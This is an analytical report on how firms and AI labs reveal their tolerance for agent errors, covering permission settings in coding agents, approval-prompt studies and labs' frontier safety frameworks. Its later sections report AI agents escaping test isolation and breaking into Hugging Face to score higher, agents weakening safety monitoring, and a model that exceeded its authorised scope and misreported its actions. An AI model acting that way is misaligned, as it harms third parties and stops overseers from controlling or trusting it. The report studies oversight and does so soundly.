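Economists know that people with different preferences can make the same choice because their beliefs differ. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six imaginary proposers, one for each combination of two preferences (selfish or fair) and three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. The best offer was exactly half for four of the six proposers, including two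 selfish ones.

Researchers usually handle this problem by assuming that people know the true odds. Manski thought this assumption was often implausible, because a decision maker has to learn the odds from limited data, just as an economist does. It is especially implausible for an AI agent's worst failures, because nobody knows their true odds.

Oil companies also seem to misjudge how much they will find. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* compare companies' forecasts with their actual finds. Across 195 exploration wells drilled between 1990 and 1997, companies overestimated the oil and gas by an average factor of 2.5. For oil discoveries between 2007 and 2016, the factor was 1.4.

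An error of that size can badly distort an estimate of R. Suppose a company pays $5 million for the well in Walls's example because it expects a successful well to bring in $50 million. An analyst who knows how such wells usually turn out puts the gain at about $36 million, which is $50 million divided by 1.4. The analyst then infers an R of $72 million from the payment when the real one is $41 million, mistaking the company's optimism for a greater willingness to take risks. The Norwegian companies also underestimated their chance of finding anything, which would push the estimate the other way, so an analyst can't simply apply a standard correction.

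Companies forecast no better when deciding whether to develop a field they had already found. *Production Forecasting* (Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, 2020) compared forecasts with output over the first four years for 32 Norwegian fields. Output was below the middle forecast at 27 fields and within the forecast range at only 10, although the range should have contained about 80% of results. The paper found no improvement since the mid-1990s, even though companies' methods for modeling uncertainty had become much more sophisticated.

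A decision about how much to invest reveals more than a yes or no, because it implies a single value of R instead of a minimum. *How to Estimate your Tolerance for Risk*, a guide to choosing shares in drilling ventures, recommends calculating a company's "apparent risk tolerance" from the shares it took in the past. The retailer could do something similar if it had been free to let the agent handle any fraction of refunds, with the saving and the possible loss both proportional to that fraction. Choosing 30% would imply an R of about $10.6 million if it believed the chance of failure was 1%, and about $4.0 million if it believed 0.1%, so the retailer would still have to know which belief it held.

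### Decisions that reveal little about tolerance

Sometimes nobody weighed the risk when making a past decision. A manager at a retailer may give a refund agent the same permissions as the previous software because the form was already filled in that way. An analyst can detect this kind of habit by checking whether decisions changed when the stakes did. If the retailer kept the same approval rule after its average refund rose from $40 to $400, the rule is probably weak evidence of how much loss the retailer would accept.

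The person who made the decision may also have had little to lose. An operations manager who gets credit for shorter queues, and would have left before any inquiry into a $50 million fraud, can reasonably ignore most of that loss. His decision then reflects his incentives more than the retailer's R. A manager who fears for his job has the opposite effect, making the retailer look more cautious than it is.

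Ignorance of a risk is harder to spot afterwards. If nobody at the retailer had considered that a fraudster might find wording that makes the agent pay every time, they acted as if the chance were zero, which is consistent with any R. After the fraud, they may still claim that they had accepted the risk, because admitting they never considered it could be more embarrassing.

Even people who know the odds may not use them as the formula assumes. *Personal ruin versus corporate profit* applies prospect theory to decisions in the oil industry. In this psychological theory of choice, people replace probabilities with their own decision weights and give losses more weight than gains. The resulting departures from expected value cost companies most when the chance of success was low. A director could likewise write down a 0.1% chance of disaster but decide as if it were 1%. Her R would then look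 lower than it would if she took her own estimate at face value.

### Records that would separate the explanations

Manski proposed asking people for their probabilities instead of assuming them. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) reviews the research that has since done so. For example, someone who saves little for retirement might be impatient, or she might expect generous payments from the government. If economists ask her what payments she expects, they can estimate her patience with fewer assumptions.

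A firm can do the same by having someone write down the chance of each serious failure before every decision. Each estimate should be dated to show that it was made before the result was known. Norwegian operators report both their forecasts and their results up to six months after drilling, so they could adjust a forecast to fit the result. Forecasts can also be skewed by the interests of the people who make them. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate suspected that companies' forecasts in license applications were partly strategic, and Bratvold and colleagues considered both deliberate manipulation and honest error as possible reasons output fell short. A retailer should therefore get its estimates from someone who gains nothing if the agent goes ahead, such as a fraud investigator, and later compare them with what happened.

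The firm also needs to record which options it rejected and who made each decision. An invented log for the retailer shows how these details help.

| Agent | Yearly saving | Possible loss | Chance written down | Decision | Implied R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $2.0 million | $50 million | 1% | Board accepted | At least $21 million |
| Stock orders | $1.0 million | $30 million | 2% | Board rejected | At most $31 million |
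| Supplier payments | $1.2 million | $50 million | 2% | Operations manager accepted | At least $138 million |

The board's two decisions put its R between $21 million and $31 million. If the retailer had recorded only the agents it accepted, it would have no upper limit for R, and its log would be equally consistent with a board indifferent to risk. Company filings like those Walls used have the same problem because they cover only the wells a company drilled.

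No single R fits all three decisions. The retailer would appear to contradict itself if the records didn't name who made each decision, but since they do, it can ask the operations manager what he was thinking. He might be far bolder than the board, he might have expected someone else to take the blame, or he might never have read the estimate.

Writing down the probabilities matters just as much. If the retailer had not done so for the stock-ordering agent, a director might later have recalled the chance of failure as 1% instead of 2%. Rejecting the agent would then imply an R of at most $14 million, which would seem to contradict the board's decision on refunds. A retailer that approves only a few agents a year will fill such a log slowly, although its employees decide much more often what each agent may do without asking for approval.

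## What do permission settings show about tolerance for agent errors?

AI coding agents write and run software, and they regularly stop to request permission for the next action. Developers who use them therefore decide many times a day what an agent may do. The companies that sell these agents have counted how people respond. The retailer may have similar records if its engineers use a coding agent to maintain the refund system.

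### How a coding agent asks for approval

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's documentation, in manual mode it asks the developer for approval, through a permission prompt, before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The developer can refuse, approve the action once, or approve it and tell the agent to stop asking about similar commands. If she chooses the last option, Claude Code saves a rule in her settings, and later commands that match the rule run without a prompt.

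She can also widen the agent's permissions for a whole session. In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier reviews actions in her place and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond her request. Bypass mode removes nearly all the checks, and she can turn it on by typing an option named "dangerously skip permissions". In plan mode, by contrast, the agent proposes a course of action and normally edits nothing until she accepts it.

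OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and requests approval to act outside it. OpenAI says in its documentation that users can configure these limits "based on your risk tolerance". This advice helps only users who know their risk tolerance.

### What changes with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported how people's supervision of Claude Code changed as they used it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions increased too. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

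Anthropic thought the gradual rise in automatic approval suggested "a steady accumulation of trust". In its view, experienced users stop approving each step and watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. Its own staff had some reason to trust Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A user who expects fewer errors can give an agent more autonomy without becoming more tolerant of errors.

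However, the people with 750 sessions used the agent unusually often. The data on automatic approval covered people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start.

The interruptions are also weak evidence that people were watching for danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Stopping the agent from doing something harmful was not among the five most common reasons. Someone watching for a clumsy approach to a problem could still miss a command that deletes a database, and they can't interrupt a command that finishes in a second.

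### Do people read the prompts?

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

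Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users were approving by reflex, but a high rate doesn't show this by itself. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. The reviewer approved about 99% of the real requests it judged, yet refused 90% of the artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Claude Code's users may therefore have been willing to accept some harm, approved requests without reading them, or correctly judged that nearly every request was safe.

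Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers helps separate these explanations. The testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

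A person has to do three things to stop a dangerous command:

share caught = share read × share recognized as dangerous × share refused once recognized.

Testers in the experiment caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their understanding of commands and their willingness to accept harm probably didn't change that much in one session, whereas attention fades easily. The drop therefore suggests that people approve individual prompts through inattention rather than by recognizing the danger and accepting it. This isn't conclusive, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who had clicked fastest all along.

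The testers also weren't risking anything of their own, since the code wasn't theirs. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could destroy her employer's data, or less carefully if she had a deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer with three hours to deliver some work who said, "I'm not going to read anything." So 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often the retailer's engineers would catch a destructive command.

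Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who work in software and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and he "stopped caring". The researchers warned designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve requests out of tiredness or pressure to deliver.

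Developers who carefully review their agents' code seem about as likely as other developers to approve agents' actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, about half of whom carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The actions included reading passwords and running destructive commands, whose effects might never appear in the code.

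One of Wu and colleagues' results looks more like real tolerance of a known risk. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. But most developers in the full sample said they were very concerned about unsafe commands, so those who skipped close review may have been worried and failed to act on it.

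Justified trust should look different, with people relaxing where mistakes do little harm and taking more care where they do serious harm. Respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they did this, with 77% checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully and 82% more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Both surveys relied on volunteers' self-reports, and Wu and colleagues had to discard 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had rushed through them. Still, neither research team sells an agent, and both found the same weakness that the vendors describe in prompts.

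### When people do judge

Claude Code's users refused only 3% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they had not stopped paying attention altogether. Another study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that in a typical session people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Plans concern what to do, which people still mostly decide themselves.

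A plan also gives them more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a bare command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but permits whatever the file contains. Approval prompts that people couldn't properly understand contributed to the damage in 31 of the reports, and automatic approval contributed in 80.

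Rejecting a plan is also easy, so the 39% is weaker evidence of caution. A developer would choose "No, keep planning" even to change a minor detail. The figure shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not how much harm they would accept.

The same person may approve or refuse the same action depending on how the software asks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first chose a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

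The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. But when the assistant asked about actions that went beyond the request, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Part of this gap arises because the people most opposed to an action had chosen "never", so they weren't asked. When automatic refusals and actions that ran under "allow" rules are included, 60% of the unrequested actions still went through. Yan assigned some of the rule-writers after the random assignment had ended, and no real money was at stake. Even so, a firm that requires its agents to ask before spending money shouldn't assume that its employees will say no.

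Bypass mode is better evidence of tolerance than a click on a prompt, because a person has to choose it deliberately. But that choice also depends on the alternatives. Trębacz and colleagues found that the frequent interruptions in Codex frustrated people, who switched to full access or wrote rules that were far too broad. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Since they work at an AI company, they presumably had some idea of the risk, but they may have accepted it because the alternative was answering prompts all day. Similarly, ASX stayed outside its tolerance because switching off a settlement system would have been worse.

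Some developers who bypass every check may have accepted little risk. A developer might be working on a spare computer that holds nothing valuable, and in Anthropic's figures her session would count the same as one on a computer with access to customers' bank details.

### When nobody chose the setting

Anthropic used its August data to justify a new default. From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another mode. The company's documentation now lists auto mode as the default for terminal sessions on every plan, with some exceptions. Anthropic also had a reason besides safety, since auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption. It reported that teams using auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes.

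The tester experiment is a good argument for the change when people have stopped reading the commands they approve. At the rates in that experiment, people would let about 17 of 20 dangerous commands run, and the classifier would let about 2 run. The argument is weaker for people who do read them. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%, and Anthropic conceded that the switch was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

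Other vendors have come to the same conclusion. Gomes and McPeak reported in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor, another coding tool, had made its own automated reviewer the default for new users because people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. The reviewer blocked about 4% of the actions it checked, and users were interrupted in only about 7% of chats. All three companies benefit if customers accept fewer prompts, which is a reason to give some weight to the smaller independent surveys.

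A change in the default permission mode can look like a change in tolerance. Suppose the retailer has 40 engineers. In July, 10 of them have chosen bypass mode and the other 30 have never opened the settings page, so 25% work without routine prompts. By September, a new default has put those 30 in auto mode, and the figure is 100%. Someone who saw only the two percentages might conclude that the retailer had become much more tolerant of agent errors, although no engineer had changed a setting between July and September.

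The old default could mislead in the same way. When Claude Code started everyone in manual mode, a new user who had never thought about risk looked cautious. Anthropic noted in its February study that the defaults pushed new users towards approving each action. Part of the rise from 20% to over 40% may therefore come from people discovering a setting they would have chosen on the first day.

A developer may also change modes without making a decision about risk. When she accepts a plan, the first option usually reads "Yes, and use auto mode", so she may loosen the agent's permissions while thinking only about the plan. Her choice reveals more if she had to go out of her way to make it. For example, Claude Code asks some people who have saved a different mode whether they want to change to auto mode, and someone who declines has at least considered the question.

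### Whose tolerance is it?

Suppose the retailer confirms that an engineer read the options and deliberately chose bypass mode. It has learned something about her tolerance for agent errors but not the board's, because she, like the operations manager who wanted shorter queues, would bear little of the possible loss.

Developers differ widely in what they allow agents to do. Wu and colleagues asked each developer how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the answers, compared with 2% for differences between activities. If settings followed an employer's view of the stakes, the activity would probably matter more. But the developers worked for many employers or for themselves, so some of the 28% may reflect differences in their employers' policies. Most of the remaining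 variation had no clear source.

A setting that the firm imposes reflects its risk appetite more closely. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that an organization can distribute permission rules to all its developers, who can also add their own. Administrators can fix the starting mode for everyone or turn auto mode off. OpenAI has published a configuration for its own use of Codex that requires the agent to operate inside the sandbox, so an engineer covered by it can't choose full access. But a security team probably wrote the rule, and it is evidence of the board's appetite only if the board knew roughly what the rule permitted.

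If the retailer doesn't enforce any permission settings, its exposure depends largely on the engineers who choose the loosest ones. Thirty-nine of its 40 engineers might approve every command by hand while one runs the agent in bypass mode on a laptop that can reach the payments database. The average setting would look cautious, but one bad command on that laptop could do more damage than all the other engineers' mistakes combined.

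### Comparing the logs with the policy

In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did. A firm checking whether its practice matches its policy needs several kinds of records, because each kind is incomplete.

| Record | What the firm can learn from it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dated settings files | Which rules the firm, a project or a developer wrote | Whether anyone considered the defaults |
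| Changes of permission mode | Who switched modes during a session, and often how | Why they switched |
| Permission decisions | Whether a person approved an action, refused it or saved a lasting rule | Whether that person read the prompt |
| Actions the agent completed | What the agent did, if the firm turned on detailed logging | Whether the action caused harm |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Which errors people noticed | Errors that nobody noticed |

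Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code can export the middle three. When a person answers a prompt, the log records whether they approved the action for now, approved it permanently or refused. When the software decides without a prompt, the log usually gives the source only as "config". That label covers company policy, a developer's own rule, the current mode and several other possibilities, so the firm has to check the settings files from the same date to find out which one applied.

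The retailer could start with one sentence of its policy, such as "an employee approves every change to the payments database". Suppose the logs show 400 such changes in three months. Engineers approved 60 of them individually, and 340 ran automatically with "config" as the source. The settings files show that in April one engineer told the agent to stop asking about that type of command. In an ordinary terminal session, Claude Code logs her choice once as a person's decision and logs every later command that matches the rule as "config", so that one choice could account for all 340 automatic changes.

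Her click is weak evidence of what the retailer will tolerate, since she may have been tired or in a hurry. The retailer would learn more by showing the manager responsible for the payments database the 340 changes and any errors among them, then recording whether he removes the rule.

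## What do AI labs say they will tolerate, and what do they do?

The retailer's refund agent runs on a model that another company trained. That company decided the model was safe enough to release before the retailer could decide how many wrong payments to accept. AI labs, the leading developers of such models, explain how they make these release decisions in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on the severe risks of their most capable models. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published the frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

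### Limits with no figure behind them

The invented bank derived its limits from a figure, $12 million in losses. AI labs have mostly written limits without such a figure. Their frameworks describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and what safeguards the lab would then need. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also includes conditions for halting development.

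How much risk a lab will tolerate therefore depends on what it means by words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptable". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from SaferAI, examines what the twelve frameworks commit each company to. It scores each company on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard). Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

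Most companies scored even lower on defining a risk tolerance.

| What the framework should contain | Best score | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| The most the company will accept for each kind of risk, at least in words | Meta, 75% | All but four companies scored 25% or more |
| A tolerance that combines severity with probability | Meta, OpenAI and Magic, 10% | No company stated one |
| Outside guidance or public input on the tolerance | Google DeepMind, 10% | Nearly all scored 0% |
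| All the criteria on defining a tolerance | Meta, 22% | OpenAI scored 16%, xAI 13% and most others below 10% |

OpenAI scored at least 50% for describing its tolerance in words. It defined severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It scored only 10% for combining severity with probability, because Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell how likely such harm would have to be before OpenAI refused the risk. If the harm were 1,000 deaths, OpenAI's definition would be consistent with accepting a yearly chance of one in a hundred, which is ten expected deaths a year, or one in a million, which is one expected death every thousand years.

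The labs are least specific about the danger closest to the retailer's problem, an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. xAI set a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage for misuse of its models, but none for losing control of them. Google DeepMind declined to attach "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to its thresholds for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

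A company can also remove a threshold after a model has crossed it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. Although the draft was not binding, the episode resembles Credit Suisse's decision to raise its limits on Archegos.

The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a careless lab that writes well can outscore a careful one that publishes little. They also gave credit for having a threshold without checking whether it was set at a sensible level. And SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

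### Is it too early for numbers?

The labs' main reply is that nobody can yet measure these risks well enough. Cohere left the risk of autonomous models out of its framework because studies of it were "limited in their methodological maturity". OpenAI conceded in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it would be hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

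Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores might be natural in such a young field. Even a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk. But it would score 54% overall, three times the median, so most labs could do much better by adopting practices their competitors already use. Some of the missing practices also don't require measuring risk. For example, a lab that doesn't know how large a risk is can still ask outsiders how much they would accept.

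The researchers gave two reasons for labs to state their risk tolerance explicitly. A lab that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it. An explicit tolerance also makes it obvious when a lab lowers its standards.

The reply also confuses the probability of a failure with the probability a lab would accept. A lab could state what it would accept while remaining very unsure how likely failure is. A tolerance of one in a million would be of little practical use to a lab that can't distinguish that risk from one in a thousand, but publishing the figure would show outsiders that the lab can't make that distinction, which is useful for them to know.

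In its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from hacking, from biological and other weapons, and from loss of control. It says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and that it considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding what is acceptable. But its explanation of that decision doesn't include a probability it would accept, and it still calls most of its thresholds for loss of control exploratory.

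OpenAI's newer framework counts harm as severe from just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote the newer framework to comply with Californian and European law and warned that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so the lower threshold doesn't mean the company has become more cautious.

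Like the Financial Stability Board, the EU requires a procedure but lets each company choose how much risk to accept. A developer can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies with the AI Act. It must then decide in advance how it will judge whether each severe risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of capability, and it must leave a safety margin. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must not go ahead. The developer may include risk estimates in its tiers, but it doesn't have to state what probability of harm it would accept.

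### A promise to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic used to have something close to a stop rule, which is a commitment to pause or restrict an activity once a measurement crosses a threshold. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, linked capability levels to required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

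Version 3.0 removed that promise on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes published risk reports, external review of them, recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

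Anthropic seems to have become willing to train a model without safeguards it had once considered necessary. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw this as a broken commitment. They could easily see the change because the earlier promise had been specific. Stelling and colleagues expected an explicit tolerance to have this benefit.

However, the old promise in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had equally dangerous models without similar safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. Anthropic's tolerance for danger to the world may therefore have stayed the same while its view of its competitors changed. If a less careful lab would build the same model a few months later, pausing would lose Anthropic money and do little to reduce the danger.

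That argument makes a lab's tolerance depend on what other labs do. Suppose ten labs each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. Each can truthfully call its own share small, but together they create a risk of about 1%, which perhaps none would have accepted alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone stopped. So a lab that keeps going may dislike the risk as much as its critics do.

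### What OpenAI did after its agents broke out

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced so the tests would show their full abilities. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives OpenAI's account. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Axios, they were trying to score higher on the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training.

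*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was responding by pausing its frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. OpenAI said it was also securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. By late September, OpenAI also wanted developers to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

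OpenAI may have been willing to risk a breakout and changed its mind when one occurred, or it may have sincerely believed that its controls would hold. Only an estimate of how likely the models were to escape, written before the test, could show which explanation is right.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the pause, which was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's own framework required safeguards during the development of such a model, so the pause may show a stated limit working roughly as intended. An outsider can't tell whether the threshold would have led OpenAI to pause without the breach.

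OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework as Astra neared that threshold. The timing alone is a reason to look closely at the changes, because Credit Suisse's managers switched to a milder scenario when a client exceeded its limit. The rewrite would be reassuring if it set stricter conditions for continuing with Astra, and worrying if it loosened them.

The Hugging Face breach was one of several failures. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Several weeks may therefore have passed between the first cases and the pause. What this shows about OpenAI's risk appetite depends more on when it discovered the cases than on when they happened. If OpenAI knew about them at the time, it tolerated them until a serious one reached another company.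 If it discovered them later, while searching its records after the breach, they suggest poor detection.

Publishing the cases is mildly encouraging, since a company that wanted only to protect its reputation would have preferred to keep quiet, though this one may have expected journalists or regulators to find out anyway. On October 20, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reported that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for this. The cases matter because the company had made monitoring a large part of its response. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when employees use a model, and further safeguards once the public can use it.

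### A model that missed the bar

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of its tolerance, because the company had a finished product and chose not to sell it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had been due to power ChatGPT and Codex the following month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

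OpenAI had released the predecessor and rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. If nothing else had changed between the two decisions, its tolerance for these two faults should lie between the two models' scores, as in the retailer's decision log. But a summer of breaches had given OpenAI better reason to think that a poor test score would lead to real trouble. The same score could therefore have become unacceptable even if OpenAI's tolerance for harm had not changed.

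Another weakness of using the previous model as the standard is that the level of misbehavior OpenAI accepts then depends on how badly that model behaved. Customers would want to know how often a new model exceeds its authority, as well as whether it does so more often than the last one did.

Safety may not have been OpenAI's only motive. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions is a poor product, and a retailer that let it issue refunds would soon complain. Another incident would also have hurt OpenAI's reputation at a time when journalists and governments were already watching its agents. The decision was still real, but these motives suggest that OpenAI might be less strict about a danger that customers never notice.

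### Slowing down without an incident

In November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic chose to delay its next model. Its chief executive announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

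In November, Anthropic did more than it had promised, unlike ASIC's Australian firms, which did less. Amodei said no incident had prompted the six-week delay, which makes it stronger evidence of Anthropic's risk tolerance than a pause forced by a breach. He also called six weeks very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

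Either new information or a lower tolerance for risk could explain the delay. In September, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. If Anthropic thought its next model would be more dangerous than it had expected in February, it would need better safeguards to keep the risk at the same level. The delay also probably set Anthropic back less against its competitors than it would have in the spring, because OpenAI had paused some of its own training in the meantime.

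Anthropic was open about wanting to persuade others. Amodei proposed legislation that would slow the whole industry, and said Anthropic's voluntary measures demonstrated its belief in those principles. A company that asks for a law has reason to show that it can comply with one. This would explain why Anthropic announced the delay so prominently, but not why it would accept the cost of delaying if it saw no danger.

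Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He gives no figure for "very small" and no test result that would change the company's mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts his belief about the risks more than he argues for it, and added that he has to hold it because Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to improve everyone's standards would otherwise make no sense. Anthropic's appetite for risk is therefore hard to separate from its estimate of the risk, even in principle, because the same people have an interest in both.

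Decisions like these are also hard for outsiders to rely on, because a lab that voluntarily delays one model can decline to delay the next. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### People who never agreed

When the retailer's agent wrongly pays a refund, the retailer loses the money, but a lab's models can harm people outside the lab. The models in OpenAI's test broke into Hugging Face's systems, though Hugging Face had no part in setting the test's safeguards. The harms in the frameworks are far larger, and most of the people who would suffer them are neither shareholders nor customers of any lab.

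The methods for measuring a company's attitude to risk are poorly suited to this. Smith argues for boldness on the assumption that shareholders spread their money across many companies, but nobody can diversify away a risk to their own life. Howard's rule against imposing large risks without consent would forbid much of what the labs do if the danger is as serious as some of their own leaders say.

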